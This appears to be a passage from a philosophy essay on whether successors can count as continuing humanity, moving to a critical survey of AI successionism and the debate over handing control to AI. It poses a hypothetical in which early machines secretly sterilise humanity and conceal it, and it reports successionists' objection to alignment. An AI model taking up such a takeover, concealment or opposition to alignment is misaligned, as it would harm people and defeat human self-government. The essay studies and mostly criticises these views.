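Perhaps successors count as continuing us if they accept us as their forebears. Theodore Sider's *Asymmetric Personal Identity* describes Mitty, a bored suburbanite by day who fights crime by night. Nighttime Mitty remembers the day, but Daytime Mitty doesn't know about the night. Sider judges that Nighttime Mitty was Daytime Mitty, although Daytime Mitty will not be Nighttime Mitty. This asymmetry is easier to accept for continuation than for numerical identity, which normally runs in both directions. Posthumans who remembered human lives from the inside might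 be right to say "we were human", even if no one today could look forward to being one of them.

But a successor's word is not enough, since anyone can claim distinguished ancestors. A conqueror may call himself the heir of a dynasty he has just wiped out, and find scholars who agree. Requiring each side to accept the other, in the spirit of Morton's point about future people who identify with us as we do with them, would exclude some impostors, but not du Tilh, because the family he claimed accepted him for a while. It would also exclude too many genuine successors. A son who has changed his name and whose mother has disowned him may still run the bakery she founded the way she taught him.

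Acceptance therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for continuation. It has a more modest use when the facts favor neither successor. If the people of the last settlement choose North, North has the authority to look after them, even though South is just as conscientious. Shkrob draws this distinction between having a characteristic and holding a status that belonged to the predecessor.

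Accepting the wrong claimant need not be final either. In Shkrob's framework, a decision to exclude somebody stays on the record, but people can later recognise one of the excluded party's descendants. This is possible only while such descendants exist, so a population that exterminated its rivals, rather than just disowning them, would lose the option.

### Three routes to the same successors

Suppose three different histories could each lead to exactly the same population of artificial minds on Earth in the year 2600. These minds learned to think from human culture, they are conscious and curious, and they love one another. In the first history, people raised them alongside their own children for centuries, and fewer families in each generation wanted biological babies, until there were none. In the second, everyone alive agreed, after long discussion, to have no more children. In the third,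 the first machines sterilised everyone with a virus and hid what they had done, so later machines never found out.

If only what successors are like matters, the verdict has to be the same for every history. The same is true under Parfit's widest version of Relation R, which allows any cause, as long as the mental links are the same. So anyone who thinks the population in the third history does not continue us has to point to something that happened before that population existed.

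Korsgaard's account of agency suggests that people who agree to have no more children are carrying out a decision, even if it is humanity's last joint decision, whereas sterilisation by a secret virus is something that happens to them. On this view, the takeover interrupts our agency because nobody heard our objections, let alone answered them. Later machines could partly repair this if they discovered what had happened, condemned it and asked what we would have wanted. Projects can survive violence, as Archimedes' mathematics did after a Roman soldier killed him.

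Under inheritance law in many countries, a man who murders his mother cannot inherit her house. He is still her son, and he may have her sense of humour and follow her trade. Similarly, violence takes away a successor's right to our place much more clearly than it takes away the successor's connection with us.

Stipulating identical minds also leaves out a practical difficulty, which is that a real takeover would be strong evidence that the successors did not have the values we hoped for. Beings prepared to sterilise us would probably not share our respect for other people, and might pass that indifference on.

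In *Why I am not a successionist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Nina Panickssery compares two ways of replacing chimpanzees. She accepts something like our own evolution from chimps, provided that it is extremely gradual, each generation endorses the next and there is no particular moment when anyone is replaced. In her other scenario, chimps raise llamas for meat. The llamas eventually become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet.

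The llamas differ from the chimps' evolved descendants in three ways: they are unrelated to the chimps, they act without permission, and they replace the chimps quickly. We can test these differences separately. Sterilising the chimps would be just as wrong if their own clever grandchildren did it, so kinship does not excuse the act. If the chimps had understood the llamas' proposal and freely accepted it, most people would object far less, though some would still be sad. Speed seems to matter mainly because it leaves little time to change one's mind.

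Panickssery nearly agrees about speed. She considers a simulation in which her uploaded family and their descendants evolve very fast and then come out to repopulate the Earth. She thinks this might be fine if the simulation had no errors and every life in it were as real as ours. The intermediate lives matter to her because she values her children whether or not they have children of their own. She is less certain about editing herself gene by gene into her remote descendant, but leans towards accepting it if she could reflect on every step.

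Consent is harder to obtain from a population than from one person. If nine people in ten agreed to end human reproduction, the rest could go on having children, and humans would not disappear. Stopping them would turn a voluntary replacement into a takeover, and a ban could do this without an army. One commenter on Panickssery's post suggests that most people might come to regard having an unenhanced child as child abuse, because the child's life would be so much worse than it could have been. Parents who wanted ordinary children would then face a ban imposed by other humans, whom they might have considered allies.

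### The dispute over AI successionism

These questions have become political. Sigal Samuel's Vox report *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) opens at an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the room that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Dan Faggella, the AI market researcher who organised the event, replied that Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

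The newsletter version of the report, *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, places the event at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. It describes the attendees as part of a subculture of AI successionists, who consider artificial intelligence our "rightful heir" and the next step in cosmic evolution. The Greek site in.gr's *Όταν οι μηχανές θα κληρονομήσουν τη Γη* (2026) adds that people connected with the AI companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Many successionists object to alignment, the attempt to make AI systems follow human values, because they think it is wrong to tie a superior mind to our preferences. Samuel and the podcast host Sean Illing later discussed how this vision borrows from older religious hopes of salvation and transcendence.

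Successionists give different reasons. Sutton appeals to continuation. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he says that the light of humanity, including our understanding and intelligence, "can go on without meat humans". Faggella puts more weight on how far a successor would surpass us, and has written of a kind of being "that is above man as man is above rodents". A being that far above us might be valuable without continuing anything of ours, just as we do not continue the projects of mice.

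Sutton also thinks that succession, whether to AI or to augmented humans, is inevitable. He gave Patel an argument in four steps: nobody runs the world according to an agreed plan, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Patel accepted all four. But the argument doesn't show that these beings ought to have power, and Sutton allows that the outcome could be good or bad.

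He encourages people to feel positive about succession anyway, because people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building one would be a triumph of that effort. He also sees succession as a change in the history of the universe, from living things that copy themselves without understanding how they work to designed minds that could understand and improve their own design. Patel replied that even if we count AIs as part of humanity, this should not reassure us, because the Nazis were human too and we would not want to hand them the future. Patel would rather give AIs sound values without planning their lives for them, as parents try to do with their children.

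Sutton prefers a comparison with children that gives AIs more freedom. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him, from a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, asking whether parents would want a button that turns off a child who does the wrong thing. Decent parents wouldn't want the button, but they would call the police if a grown child tried to murder the family. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* also describes the essay. Price asked whether Sutton would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, and Sutton began by saying that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA". One can agree about DNA and still think that this misses what is wrong with killing people, since they would lose their lives as well as their genes.

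Sutton told Patel it was very important that any change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people", so it would be unfair to conclude that he favours a violent takeover. Successionists who treat this as a strict condition have to oppose most of the outcomes their critics fear. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, told Jacobin that people with Sutton's outlook were "playing dice with humanity's future" and that their conduct should be a crime. Bengio objects to the risk, and his objection would hold even if well-made machines could carry on our understanding.

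In The Trajectory's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, an interview with Faggella, the cosmologist Martin Rees makes his answer depend on whether our successors are conscious. He regards humanity as a stepping stone to minds that will design their own successors, and thinks wasting the chance of a far more diverse future would be more tragic than losing our species. Whether or not he is right about which loss would be worse, consciousness alone cannot oblige us to step aside, because our neighbours are conscious too and, though we owe them a good deal, we don't have to give them our homes.

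Among the critics, Panickssery prefers her own kind as she prefers her family, and would not sterilise her relatives to replace them with kinder and cleverer people. She does not claim that biological bodies have objective value that machines lack, which she thinks would be hard to justify. A commenter answers that he also has an inborn urge to hurt people who oppose him, and works hard to resist it. The comparison shows that having an instinct does not justify acting on it. But few people are ashamed of loving their families, whereas most who think carefully about their urge to hurt opponents are ashamed of it.

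Jan Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, mainly examines why successionist ideas spread. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to see themselves as good. An ideology that presents the end of humanity as a noble achievement relieves this tension. Kulveit also accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession may one day be desirable, then relying on the much bolder claim that the succession likely to happen if we do nothing will be good.

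The accusation about the two claims is useful, but the psychological explanation proves less. A commenter complains that it is bad form to explain opponents' motives before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar post about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit acknowledges that the main text is not a rebuttal and puts arguments against succession in an appendix. He argues there that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way only by force or trickery. He also argues that present humans have no right to choose extinction for every possible future human, or against the wishes of ancestors who struggled to get us here. Kulveit allows that a much wiser humanity might choose some kind of handover after long reflection. This is hard to reconcile with the appeal to ancestors, since their struggles would be just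 as great however wise their descendants became.

By December 2026 people in the AI industry were arguing about "handoverism", the idea of letting AI systems take charge. *Being Against Handoverism*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejecting an accusation that he wants humans to surrender their free will to AI. Amodei compares government by AI to autocracy and says people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination even if AI made better decisions. Mowshowitz replies that the companies have no better plan, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

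Amodei's argument does not depend on what AIs are like. Even if an AI shared all our values and continued our science better than we do, people would still have a reason to govern themselves. They would also have a reason to object to being replaced by it. Panickssery agrees that if human extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy AI successor. But unlike Shiller, she objects to choosing extinction to make room for one.
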